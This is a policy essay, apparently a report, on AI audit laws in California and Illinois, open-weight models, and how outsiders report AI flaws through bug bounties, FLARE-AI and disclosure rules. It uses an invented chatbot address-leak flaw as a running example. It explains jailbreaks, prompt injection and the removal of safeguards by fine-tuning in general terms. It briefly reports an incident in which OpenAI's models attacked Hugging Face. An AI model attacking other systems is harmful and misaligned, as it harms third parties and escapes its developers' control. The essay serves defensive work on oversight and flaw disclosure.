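The law's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary, and the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) confirms that no developer has to undergo an audit. Developers do have one legal reason to volunteer, because in a lawsuit over harm from a developer's model, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have gone further by creating a state commission to publish both minimum and advanced safety standards for assessing models.

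AB 1405 is more binding, but only on auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California, meaning an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, without registering with the state. California does not yet require such audits of frontier developers, so the registry may at first have little effect on them. Auditors who assess compliance with Illinois's requirements might register anyway, since the two states' framework rules are so similar that one audit could easily cover both.

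*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) bars a registered auditor from having financial or business ties that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and from auditing its own work. The auditor's report must list what it did not examine and where it lacked access or evidence. The report goes to the company that commissioned it, and AB 1405 does not require the company to publish it. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which can remove the auditor from the registry.

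Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that the California laws would lay the groundwork for later requirements. Under the laws, Illinois's audits will start a year before the deadline for California's registry.

### How much an audit can establish

Two audits of the same company can justify different levels of confidence. One auditor might read documents that the developer selected, while another interviews staff and examines the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much an auditor had to take on trust.

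At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly report on a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier AI. At the second level, a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organization. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important, but this would require new technical methods as well as more access.

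They want access to model internals, training processes, governance documents and records of how the company allocates its computing power, as well as interviews with staff. A few auditors might read the most sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or an AI system might summarize data that the company cannot share directly. Like second-level audits, Illinois's audits cover a whole organization. But the Senate's version uses the word "materials", and it is unclear whether that gives an auditor the right to question employees or test a model.

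To prevent stale results, the paper also proposes that every finding be published with the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use automated checks to detect changes in a model's behavior. Under that scheme, the GPT-4o update would have triggered a new review of the model, whereas an annual audit could have been eleven months away.

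Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain business from compulsory audits. Their claim that the two upper levels are currently out of reach is more credible because it limits what these organizations can sell.

### Paid by the company, short of staff, ticking boxes

A developer in Illinois will choose and pay its own auditor. The Senate's version forbids either side to hold a financial interest in the other and prohibits fees that depend on the result, but an auditor that writes a harsh report may still lose the next year's contract. An evaluator can also depend on a developer for things other than fees. After the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, METR's investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding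 who may verify AI*, on Senator Jerry McNerney's website. METR's analysis also relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Few nonprofits could have paid for that much computing themselves, so the investigation might have been much smaller without the credits.

The usual reply, that investors still find financial audits useful after generations of companies paying their own auditors, leaves out the public board that oversees financial auditors in the United States. Congress created that board after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. California's cooling-off rule is weak. Earlier drafts of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the enacted law only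 forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit. The law does keep a 12-month wait for people who had relevant responsibilities at a company and now want to audit it.

A state could go further by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer. Illinois already makes large developers pay the cost of administering the act, as the Daily Herald reported, so collecting the money would not be hard. This objection is the strongest of the three as long as developers choose their own auditors.

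Business groups have focused on the shortage of auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechCA told the California Legislature in 2025 that AB 1405 was premature because there were no comprehensive standards and too few qualified auditors. Lawmakers responded by delaying the start dates, from 2027 to 2029 in California and from 2027 to 2028 in Illinois. The Illinois amendments, made partly in response to concerns from Anthropic, also clarified auditors' qualifications. Demand for auditors should also be modest at first, because few companies meet both the revenue and the computing thresholds.

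But stricter independence rules will make the shortage worse. The four organizations now assessing OpenAI from the inside include some of the most experienced in the field. If one of them designs a test or control for OpenAI, AB 1405 would bar it from later auditing that work. The law lets licensed accountants meet its independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards, which could bring in large firms quickly. Accountants are used to checking whether a company followed its procedures, but few would know whether a test of a model's hacking ability was any good.

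That division of skills makes box-ticking likely. An auditor that measures a developer against its own framework will find few faults if the developer has promised little, and a developer that expects an audit has another reason to keep its promises vague. Supporters can point to the assessment of internal controls in Illinois and to California's required list of matters the auditor did not examine. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors choose their own measures and test the company against industry best practice. Even then, auditors need tests that work, and CDT warns that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remains "notoriously difficult". For the next few years, audits will probably be better at finding broken promises than at identifying dangerous models.

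### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can run a copy on their own machines. In the Senate's version, Illinois's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy. A large developer that publishes weights would therefore still owe a transparency report and an annual audit.

The developer cannot monitor a person who runs the letter trick on a laptop, because doing so leaves no record with the developer. That person can also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. An EU recall could only take down the official download. Like a repair, it would not reach the copies that people already have.

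After such a release, the developer can still test the published version with new tools and attacks, follow public discussion of how people misuse it, and warn users about what it finds. Cloud companies that host popular open models for customers may have the usage records that the developer lacks. A monitoring duty could reasonably apply to them, but the audit and framework duties in Illinois fall on developers.

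The duties of someone who modifies another company's model are less clear. Illinois adds the computing power used for later fine-tuning to that used in the original training, so a business that adapts a very large open model might also count as a frontier developer. The heaviest duties would still apply only if its revenue exceeded $500 million. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a modifier as a new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which is far more than it takes to remove safeguards.

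Open weights let outside evaluators keep the exact version they tested and repeat an experiment years later without the developer's permission, whereas a hosted model may change at any time. But the developer cannot take the weights back once it publishes them, so it has to do the most important test beforehand. In that test, it removes the safeguards itself, fine-tunes the model for the worst uses it can think of, and measures what the model can do.

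## How an outsider's flaw report reaches a developer

Developers choose which evaluators to invite and, in Illinois, will choose their auditors, but they can't choose who finds a flaw after release. Whoever finds one has to reach someone who can fix it, usually with no contract, no one they know at the company and no legal right to a reply.

Suppose the researcher with the letter trick finds that it works on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The flaw is transferable, so she has three companies to tell. (The flaw is invented, but the company policies described here are real.)

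*FLARE-AI*, by Longpre and colleagues, is the best guide to what an outsider reporting a flaw would face. It compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ran four of them, and security bodies, public databases and other organizations ran or proposed the rest. Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations, including 9 people at AI developers and 14 at universities. The experts commented on early versions of a new reporting form, and the security researchers among them used it to report real flaws they had already found.

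The team identified five recurring problems. People who find flaws struggle to locate the right reporting channel and to tell what it covers. Each form collects different information and often leaves out what the recipient needs. Recipients rarely pass reports on to other affected companies. Few systems explain what to do when the evidence itself may be illegal.

### Choosing a channel

The researcher has to establish what she has found before she writes to anyone. She asks each chatbot to complete the same letter several hundred times, using only her own name. She counts how often her address appears and notes the date and, if visible, the model version.

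Many AI companies give outsiders nowhere to report a flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, searched for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found no reporting channel at 36% of them. About 40% ran a bug bounty, a program that pays for valid reports. Another 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI flaws. Among companies that provide models, only 8% lacked a channel, but just 48% mentioned AI flaws or products.

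She has the opposite difficulty at the largest developers, which run several channels, each for different flaws. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, or which one applied to their flaw. Even fewer knew of coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps finders and software makers handle a vulnerability together.

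The letter trick does not fit any category in OpenAI's rules. In March OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It lists hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's own secrets and ways around account restrictions, but not the disclosure of a stranger's home address. OpenAI may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The trick could lead to harm, although the victim may never have used ChatGPT. It has no discrete remedy, because the addresses are spread across the model's weights. She would probably have to use a general form for reporting content.

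Anthropic's public bounty rules, issued on May 7, 2026, cover its infrastructure and code but exclude problems with what a model writes. Anthropic asks people to report those problems by email, with enough detail for its staff to replicate them.

Google could treat the letter trick as a content problem or as a bug, and it is arguably both. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) directs "content-based safety concerns" to the feedback button inside the product, which records the model version and the user's context. But *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) names the extraction of training data as one of the new classes of bug that came with generative AI.

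Professionals find these boundaries confusing too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported that Google's program excludes prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that a model reading it will obey them. But Longpre and colleagues found that Google defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts reports of three. The magazine may have simplified a rule about one kind of attack, but a finder who relied on the article might never have filed a report.

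### What the bounties pay for

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. All three companies exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public bounties. OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of requests, but only if they draw out dangerous biological information. They run these bounties as private programs, which people must apply to join and which require a non-disclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2026; Anthropic, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*). Anyone can submit such a jailbreak to Anthropic through a separate form, according to its *Public Vulnerability Reporting*.

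| Program | Pays for | Excludes | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks and general content problems | $7,500, according to a news aggregator | Public |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat its biology challenge | Everything else | $50,000 (raised from $25,000 in July 2026) | Accepted applicants, under a non-disclosure agreement |
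| Anthropic bug bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | No maximum in the May 2026 rules | Public |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that yield detailed biological information | Other jailbreaks | $35,000 | Accepted applicants, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Security and abuse problems in AI products | Jailbreaks and content-based safety concerns | $30,000 | Public |

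The $7,500 figure comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, but OpenAI's announcement gives no amounts. By October 2025, Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports across its programs, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn.

Companies are most willing to pay for reports of flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' accounts. For each type of AI flaw, Piao and colleagues counted how many of the companies that mention it accept reports of it. Nine out of ten accepted reports of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a company's model by sending it queries. Ten of 14 accepted prompt injection, but only 3 of 11 accepted jailbreaks and 1 of 7 accepted hallucinations.

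Google has given the fullest reasons for excluding jailbreaks from bug bounties. Brown and Jaycox explain that a jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who uses it, so its impact is hard to judge. Google rewards the first person to report a bug, but its staff cannot easily tell whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have an infinite number of jailbreaks. OpenAI argued similarly on a 2024 bounty page that model safety issues are not discrete bugs that engineers can fix directly.

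These are good reasons not to pay for each jailbreak, but they don't justify giving the reports less attention. The point about sessions also doesn't apply to the letter trick, which harms somebody outside the conversation. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates the 41% figure, but the gap is too wide for this to explain it fully.

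### Filling in the forms

The researcher now has to describe one flaw in three ways. Among the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey, OpenAI's security bounty had the shortest form, with 7 fields, and MITRE ATLAS, a project that catalogs attacks on AI systems, had the longest, with 53. OpenAI's form required 4 answers, while the form from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, required at least 18. The systems also sorted flaws and harms into different categories, so she cannot simply copy her answers from one form to another.

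Finders told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted short forms, while recipients wanted detailed ones. A long form may put off the person who found the flaw, but a vague report may take days to investigate. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, where the flaw appeared and how the finder accessed the model. Claude, for example, is available on Anthropic's website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products. Most forms, however, collected only the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

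Recipients also want to know whether a flaw is already public. If someone has posted the letter trick on social media, stalkers may be using it, and recipients should handle the report sooner. Only the forms from CERT and Google collected this information. Anthropic takes reports by email, with no fields to fill in, so researchers have to know what to include.

She may also want to hide her name, especially if she works for a competitor or fears a lawsuit. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Anthropic's was one of them, but its current bounty rules require finders to create their test accounts with an address from HackerOne, the platform that hosts the program. This ties each report to a handle, though not necessarily to a name.

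### Triage and reproduction

Anthropic promises to acknowledge a submission within three business days, and OpenAI (2025) aims to do the same for security vulnerabilities. OpenAI's target does not cover jailbreaks and other model safety problems, and Anthropic sets no separate deadline for reports of these problems sent by email. The letter trick may therefore have no promised response time at either company.

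Other companies' practices also vary. Piao and colleagues found commitments on response or resolution in 65% of the policies that mention AI flaws and 31% of those that do not. Some companies promised action within 90 days, while others said only that they would reply as soon as possible. The researchers read policies but did not file reports, so these percentages measure only what companies promised. They cite earlier studies in which people who hunt for software bugs complained of slow replies, arguments over severity and little feedback. They also describe an older case, closer to the researcher's, in which Boucher and colleagues found that a single invisible character could disrupt several companies' commercial language systems. Boucher's team told the companies but received little response, and most had not fixed the problem at the time.

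Google says it received over 140 reports in the first year of its bounty for generative AI, and that about one in six led its product teams to make a change. That rate is similar to the one for Google's other bounties, which suggests that reports about AI are no worse than reports about ordinary software. Brown and Jaycox do not break down the well over 100 reports that led to no change, which could be duplicates, mistakes, flaws outside the program's scope or real problems that staff could not reproduce.

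Reproducing a flaw is hard even when the finder has done everything right. Brown and Jaycox write that a clear report with a video is sometimes not enough, because closely related models respond differently and further training can make a problem disappear and return. When an attempt fails, the staff cannot tell whether they made an error, the finder did, or the flaw appears only once in a hundred tries.

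Rare flaws are hard to reproduce. If the letter trick works once in a thousand attempts, and each attempt is independent, an engineer who tries it 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it work. She would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. If the finder sends only a screenshot, the engineer may give up too early and close the report. With the number of attempts and successes, she can estimate how many times she needs to try.

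OpenAI accepts a report of an agent hijacked by a third party's text only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold keeps the number of reports manageable, but it is a poor measure of danger, because an attacker can put the same hidden instructions into thousands of emails and succeed many times even if only 5% of the attempts work.

The volume of reports constrains all of these programs. Anthropic may close theoretical reports written by automated scanners or AI systems, and it requires finders to prove that a vulnerability works. SecurityWeek reported that Google had temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its bounty for open-source software.

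### Repair, notice and publication

Suppose Google reproduces the trick first and adds a filter for home addresses. OpenAI and Anthropic may not know about the change, and the public catalog of software vulnerabilities might not help. OpenAI, for example, generally does not request an entry for a flaw on its own servers, and it excludes model safety problems from that process.

Eight of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed had some process for coordinating with other organizations. The developers' processes still left most of the work to the person who found the flaw. Until May 2026, Anthropic (2026) asked anyone who found a vulnerability in several AI services to "submit separate reports to each affected organization". Anthropic has since dropped this request from its policy but still promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities elsewhere.

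Under the same policy, Anthropic asks finders not to reveal a vulnerability to any third party until it has confirmed in writing that they may. This probably means the researcher may tell Google that the trick works on Gemini, but not that it also works on Claude. If so, Google's engineers lose a useful clue, because a flaw common to all three chatbots would point them toward shared training data.

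Some companies have rules for passing reports on. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other companies' software through its own research or by using the product. It may not cover an outsider's report about a rival chatbot. Before GitHub, which hosts software projects, shares any information from a report that affects another company, it tells the finder and gets that company's written commitment not to take legal action. An AI developer could do the same without any new law.

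The finder then has to decide when to publish, which is harder when three companies work at different speeds. If she publishes once Google has finished, anyone could use the method on the other two chatbots, but waiting for the slowest company keeps users of all three uninformed. OpenAI's 2024 bounty page set a target of 90 days for giving finders permission to publish. Google asks for reasonable notice but does not try to control what a finder discloses, which Brown and Jaycox sum up as "we buy bugs, not silence". Nine of the 12 systems in the survey included a route to making reports public.

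The private bounties are more restrictive. People who join Anthropic's program may not publish a jailbreak without the company's permission, even after the company has fixed it. Secrecy is easy to justify while a jailbreak can extract instructions for a biological weapon, but harder to justify once it no longer works, because other developers could still learn from it, as could researchers who want to know which defenses fail.

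### One report, many recipients

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes three proposals for changing this process. Its 34 authors include specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarizes a paper proposing that people who find flaws use a standard report and follow agreed rules of engagement. The report would include the system, the time, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, the policy it violates and tags that help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw concerns what a model writes, the finder should add statistics on how often the bad output appears. The finder already has this information and, under the proposal, could write it up once.

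They also want developers to run disclosure programs that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and that protect the people who report through them. A proper program would let finders stay anonymous and still correspond with the developer while it reproduces and fixes the flaw. Many companies offer only an email address, which is a poor substitute. The letter trick would be in scope at all three companies under such a program.

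The remaining proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would receive reports and send them to everyone who might need to act, including suppliers of training data, developers, app makers and government agencies. For a sensitive flaw, it would set the publication date and handle requests for more time, so the researcher would not have to choose between Google's schedule and the slowest company's. The center would need staff, money and the trust of competing companies, and attackers would want to steal its records of unrepaired flaws.

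The authors come from 24 organizations, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd. The last two sell bug bounty services and would gain from larger programs, but Google's involvement suggests at least some people inside a large developer consider the proposals workable. One of them is Mark Jaycox, who co-wrote the account of Google's bounty and worked on FLARE-AI.

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, puts part of this into practice. A finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, and a finder can fill in up to 30. She can then download the report and send it herself, or have the system send it to the recipients she picks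 from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The reports are machine-readable, so recipients can load them into their own systems without retyping.

For the letter trick, the researcher would complete the form once and select OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and perhaps CERT, which would save her a good deal of work. It would not change what the companies accept, so OpenAI could still decide that the flaw has no discrete remedy. It also would not coordinate their repairs, because she can state when she plans to publish but the system cannot enforce a date. FLARE-AI stores no reports by default, so it is less attractive to attackers than a central archive. But sending a working attack to dozens of recipients before anyone has repaired the flaw also risks a leak.

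There is still little evidence that FLARE-AI works. During the trials, security researchers complained of ambiguous terms and missing options for "unknown", and the team fixed these. The team has not yet measured whether people report more flaws with the system or whether developers repair them faster. An easier form might also bring many more weak reports, which triage staff would have to sort through.

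### Legal risks for the finder

The researcher may have broken a rule before she filed anything. Longpre and Appel note that companies' terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a broad reading of either could cover a script that sends the same letter hundreds of times. The most likely penalty is a suspended account, which a company can impose in minutes without going to court. Its automated monitoring may not distinguish a researcher from a stalker. Without her account, she could not finish her study or check whether a fix worked.

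Computer-misuse law is a less likely but more serious threat. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalizes access to a computer "without authorization". In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The policy also concerns security flaws, so someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias cannot be sure it covers them.

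Copyright law creates a similar gap. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works, including software. An exemption protects good-faith security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend another for research into bias and other harmful AI output, partly because it thought researchers' difficulties came more from companies' terms and account controls than from section 1201.

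Criminal law on sexual images of children may apply even to evidence for a flaw report, and no company can waive it. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this within its reporting process. Google's bounty sends finders to a separate process for illegal content. FLARE-AI blocks such submissions and shows which authorities to contact.

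To address the other risks, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper that Longpre also led, called on developers to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend their accounts for doing so. The second promise matters more day to day but is harder for developers to give, because anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. The paper suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vouch for researchers in advance.

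Companies have since done more to protect researchers from lawsuits than from losing their accounts. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI flaws, compared with 18% of the rest. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy, but decides "in our sole determination" whether the researcher acted in good faith. It makes no similar promise about accounts. The policy also sends reports of jailbreaks and harmful content to a separate email address, so it is unclear whether the promise covers people who test for them. OpenAI's 2024 bounty page, by contrast, expressly protected research on model issues, even though the bounty did not pay for it.

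In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it recognizes good-faith testing as authorized, agrees not to sue, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports the researcher if someone else takes her to court. Computer-misuse law depends on whether access was authorized, so the authorization gives her a defense that a promise not to sue does not. But the safe harbor covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. For the letter trick, she would need protection from three companies, and her safety would be limited by the weakest of their policies.

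### Employees who know about a flaw

An employee often knows more about a flaw than any outsider and risks more by reporting it. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing a covered employee who reports certain dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or is creating a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk.

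If the company retaliates, the employee can sue and recover legal fees. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Every month they must update the person who made the report on the investigation, and every quarter they must inform their officers and directors. An undated Anthropic document describes three routes for employees' safety concerns, including an emergency alert system and a general forum.

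SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it excludes billing engineers and outside contractors. It also covers only certain subjects. If a safety engineer at one of the three companies learned that colleagues had ignored the report on the letter trick, SB 53 would probably not protect her for going to the attorney general, because leaked addresses are not a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law might, if she reasonably believed that the leak violated privacy law. The researcher who sent in the report has no rights under either statute and is not guaranteed monthly updates, as an employee is under SB 53.

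## Should developers be required to accept and act on flaw reports?

The researcher who reports the letter trick may get a reply within three business days or never hear back, and both outcomes are legal. A legislature could change this, and the case for doing so is strong for a light rule but weakens as the rule demands more of developers.

### Five steps of a duty

The lightest duty would be to publish and maintain an address that accepts reports of any flaw the law covers. The developer might also have to acknowledge each report and assess it by a deadline, so that the researcher learns within a week or two whether the developer has reproduced the flaw. A stronger law would make the developer fix a confirmed flaw or explain why it will not. It could also make the developer warn others whose models probably have the same flaw. The most demanding version would also require the developer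 to publish what the flaw was and what it did in response.

Keeping a channel open and assessing reports mostly takes staff time. A duty to fix flaws or explain why they haven't been fixed gives outsiders some influence over what the company's engineers work on. Competitors can learn from warnings, and stalkers can read published reports as easily as their possible victims can.

None of the AI laws described so far gives an outsider a right to a reply. California's SB 53 only requires a frontier developer to publish a way to contact it. If a large developer promised in its safety framework to answer outside reports, the state could enforce that promise. But frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, so a company could keep the promise and still ignore reports about home addresses. The laws in New York and Illinois follow California's closely and appear to add nothing on this point. The EU AI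 Act comes closer to requiring developers to fix reported flaws. Providers must correct or withdraw a high-risk system that no longer meets the Act's requirements, regardless of who noticed the problem, but a chatbot is not automatically high-risk.

The best-known advocates of better reporting channels have focused on persuading developers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and colleagues, proposes that developers adopt broad disclosure programs, which they could do without a new law. Some governments already require such programs for ordinary software.

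### What software law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring the full set of steps. It applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. Under the official text on EUR-Lex, a manufacturer must name a single point of contact and may not limit communication with it to automated tools. It must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and procedures to "process and remediate potential vulnerabilities" that insiders or outsiders report. *Ensure vulnerability handling processes meet essential requirements*, a plain-language guide to the act's annex, adds that manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities promptly and share information about those they have patched. These duties last for the product's support period, normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is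 higher.

The act also contains a limited duty to warn. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever makes or maintains the component and, if it has written a fix, share the code. Suppose a tutoring company built an installed product around another firm's model and discovered the letter trick. If the model counts as a component, the company would have to tell the model's developer, but that developer would not have to tell its own competitors.

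Most of this is not yet in force. The handling duties begin on December 11, 2027, and will cover products already on the market only if someone substantially modifies them from then on. The duty to report to authorities started on September 11, 2026, and also covers older products, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Active exploitation requires "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited" the vulnerability, according to the definitions in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, so even convincing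 tests by the researcher would not trigger a report.

Whether the act covers an AI model depends largely on how people get it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under guidance the Commission adopted in July, users must be able to operate the software on their own side, usually after downloading or installing it. Software that runs remotely generally falls outside the act, which would exclude a chatbot in a web browser. But a product also includes any remote processing that its manufacturer designed and that the product needs for one of its functions, and a chatbot's phone app can do almost nothing without the model on the company's servers. On that reading, the act could cover the letter trick on a phone but not in a browser, even though the same model wrote both answers. The guidance is not binding, and the Commission has left the overlap with the AI Act to possible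 later guidance. The overlap is clearest for installed products that are also high-risk AI systems, because meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, including those on handling vulnerabilities, can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

It is also unclear how far the act covers downloadable models. It defines software as "computer code", and a developer could argue that weights are only numbers. Free open-source software is also exempt from the main duties unless its supplier profits from it in certain ways, such as using it to make money from other products or services. In every case, the flaw must be one that "can be exploited by a cyber threat". The letter trick probably qualifies, but a chatbot inventing case law for a lawyer's brief does not.

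CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, issued in September 2020, required US federal civilian agencies to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy within 180 days and extend it to all their internet-accessible systems within two years. Each agency must accept anonymous reports, let the general public test its systems under the policy's rules, and promise not to pursue legal action against people who follow those rules in good faith. Agencies set their own target times for handling reports. CISA recommends acknowledging a report within three business days, assessing it within seven days and resolving it within 90 days, but the directive sets no deadline for a fix. Every quarter, agencies must report figures such as how many valid vulnerabilities have been open for more than 90 days. An AI regulator could use similar figures from developers to spot slow repairs without collecting details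 of the flaws.

Under the directive, an agency also should not try to stop a finder from publishing a flaw after it is fixed. The agency may ask her to wait for a reasonable period, which CISA puts at about 90 days at most. Anthropic's private bounty would not meet that standard because it can bar publication even after a fix. Agencies must immediately tell CISA about a new vulnerability in commercial software if it is likely to affect others. CISA may know of other affected parties, so it could warn the vendor's competitors as well as the vendor.

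The directive still appears to be in force. In August 2025, CISA's list of directives marked some old orders as revoked but not this one, and the patching directive that CISA (2026) issued in June builds on two other orders. But the earlier directive binds only agencies, not the companies that supply them. A benefits office that put a commercial chatbot on its website would need the vendor's permission to invite the public to test it.

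Britain's rules are lighter and cover physical products such as smart speakers, but not chatbots on websites. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act applies to manufacturers, importers and distributors of consumer connectable products, according to HackerOne. Since April 2024, manufacturers have had to publish a contact for security reports and say when someone who reports a flaw can expect an acknowledgment and updates.

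| Step | EU Cyber Resilience Act (handling duties from December 2027) | US federal directive | UK product security rules | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open channel | Yes | Yes | Yes | A published means of contact |
| Acknowledge and assess | Must process reports | Agency sets target times | Maker states when it will acknowledge | No |
| Fix or explain | Prompt fix | Target time, no deadline | No | No |
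| Warn others | Makers of affected components | CISA, if others are likely affected | No | No |
| Publish | Information on patched vulnerabilities | No, but the finder may | No | No |

### Whether disclosure speeds up repairs

The best-known evidence that outside pressure changes vendors' behavior comes from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, an early version of a study published in a journal in 2010. The team used records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a security website, to measure how public disclosure affected the time vendors took to release a patch. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The 137% is best understood as a rate, meaning that at any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched was about 2.4 times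 as likely to do so if the vulnerability was public. It cannot refer to the share of vulnerabilities eventually patched, because vendors patched over 90% of those in the data the team later shared.

Vendors also responded more slowly to vulnerabilities that the CERT Coordination Center did not handle. Arora and colleagues suggest that this was because the center had better communication channels with vendors and gave them useful analysis. The finding offers some support for the coordination center that Longpre and colleagues want for AI, although CERT may have handled cases that vendors would have fixed quickly anyway.

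Whether public disclosure appears to speed up patching depends on statistical adjustment. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that reanalyzed the original study's data, found that vendors took longer to patch publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The post suggests that finders kept the most dangerous vulnerabilities private and vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it estimated that private disclosure delayed a patch by 35%, or 63% in a revised model. However, the post describes the first model's fit as very poor, and its printed output seems to contradict its conclusion. In this type of model, a positive coefficient means faster patching, as it does in the post for severe vulnerabilities and open-source vendors. The average effect of private disclosure is also positive, so unless the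 post mislabeled that variable, its model shows private reports leading to faster patches. The reanalysis is therefore weak evidence either way, and the main evidence for an effect is the original study.

Even if the original estimate is right, it applies only partly to AI. The study measured the effect of publication, so it provides little evidence about a law that made developers accept reports but let them forbid finders to publish. It also counted a vulnerability as repaired on the day the vendor released a patch. A developer could block the exact wording of the letter trick within an hour, and a similar study of chatbots would record a very fast patch even if a slightly different letter still worked. A better study would measure how often the flaw appears before the report, after the repair and some months later.

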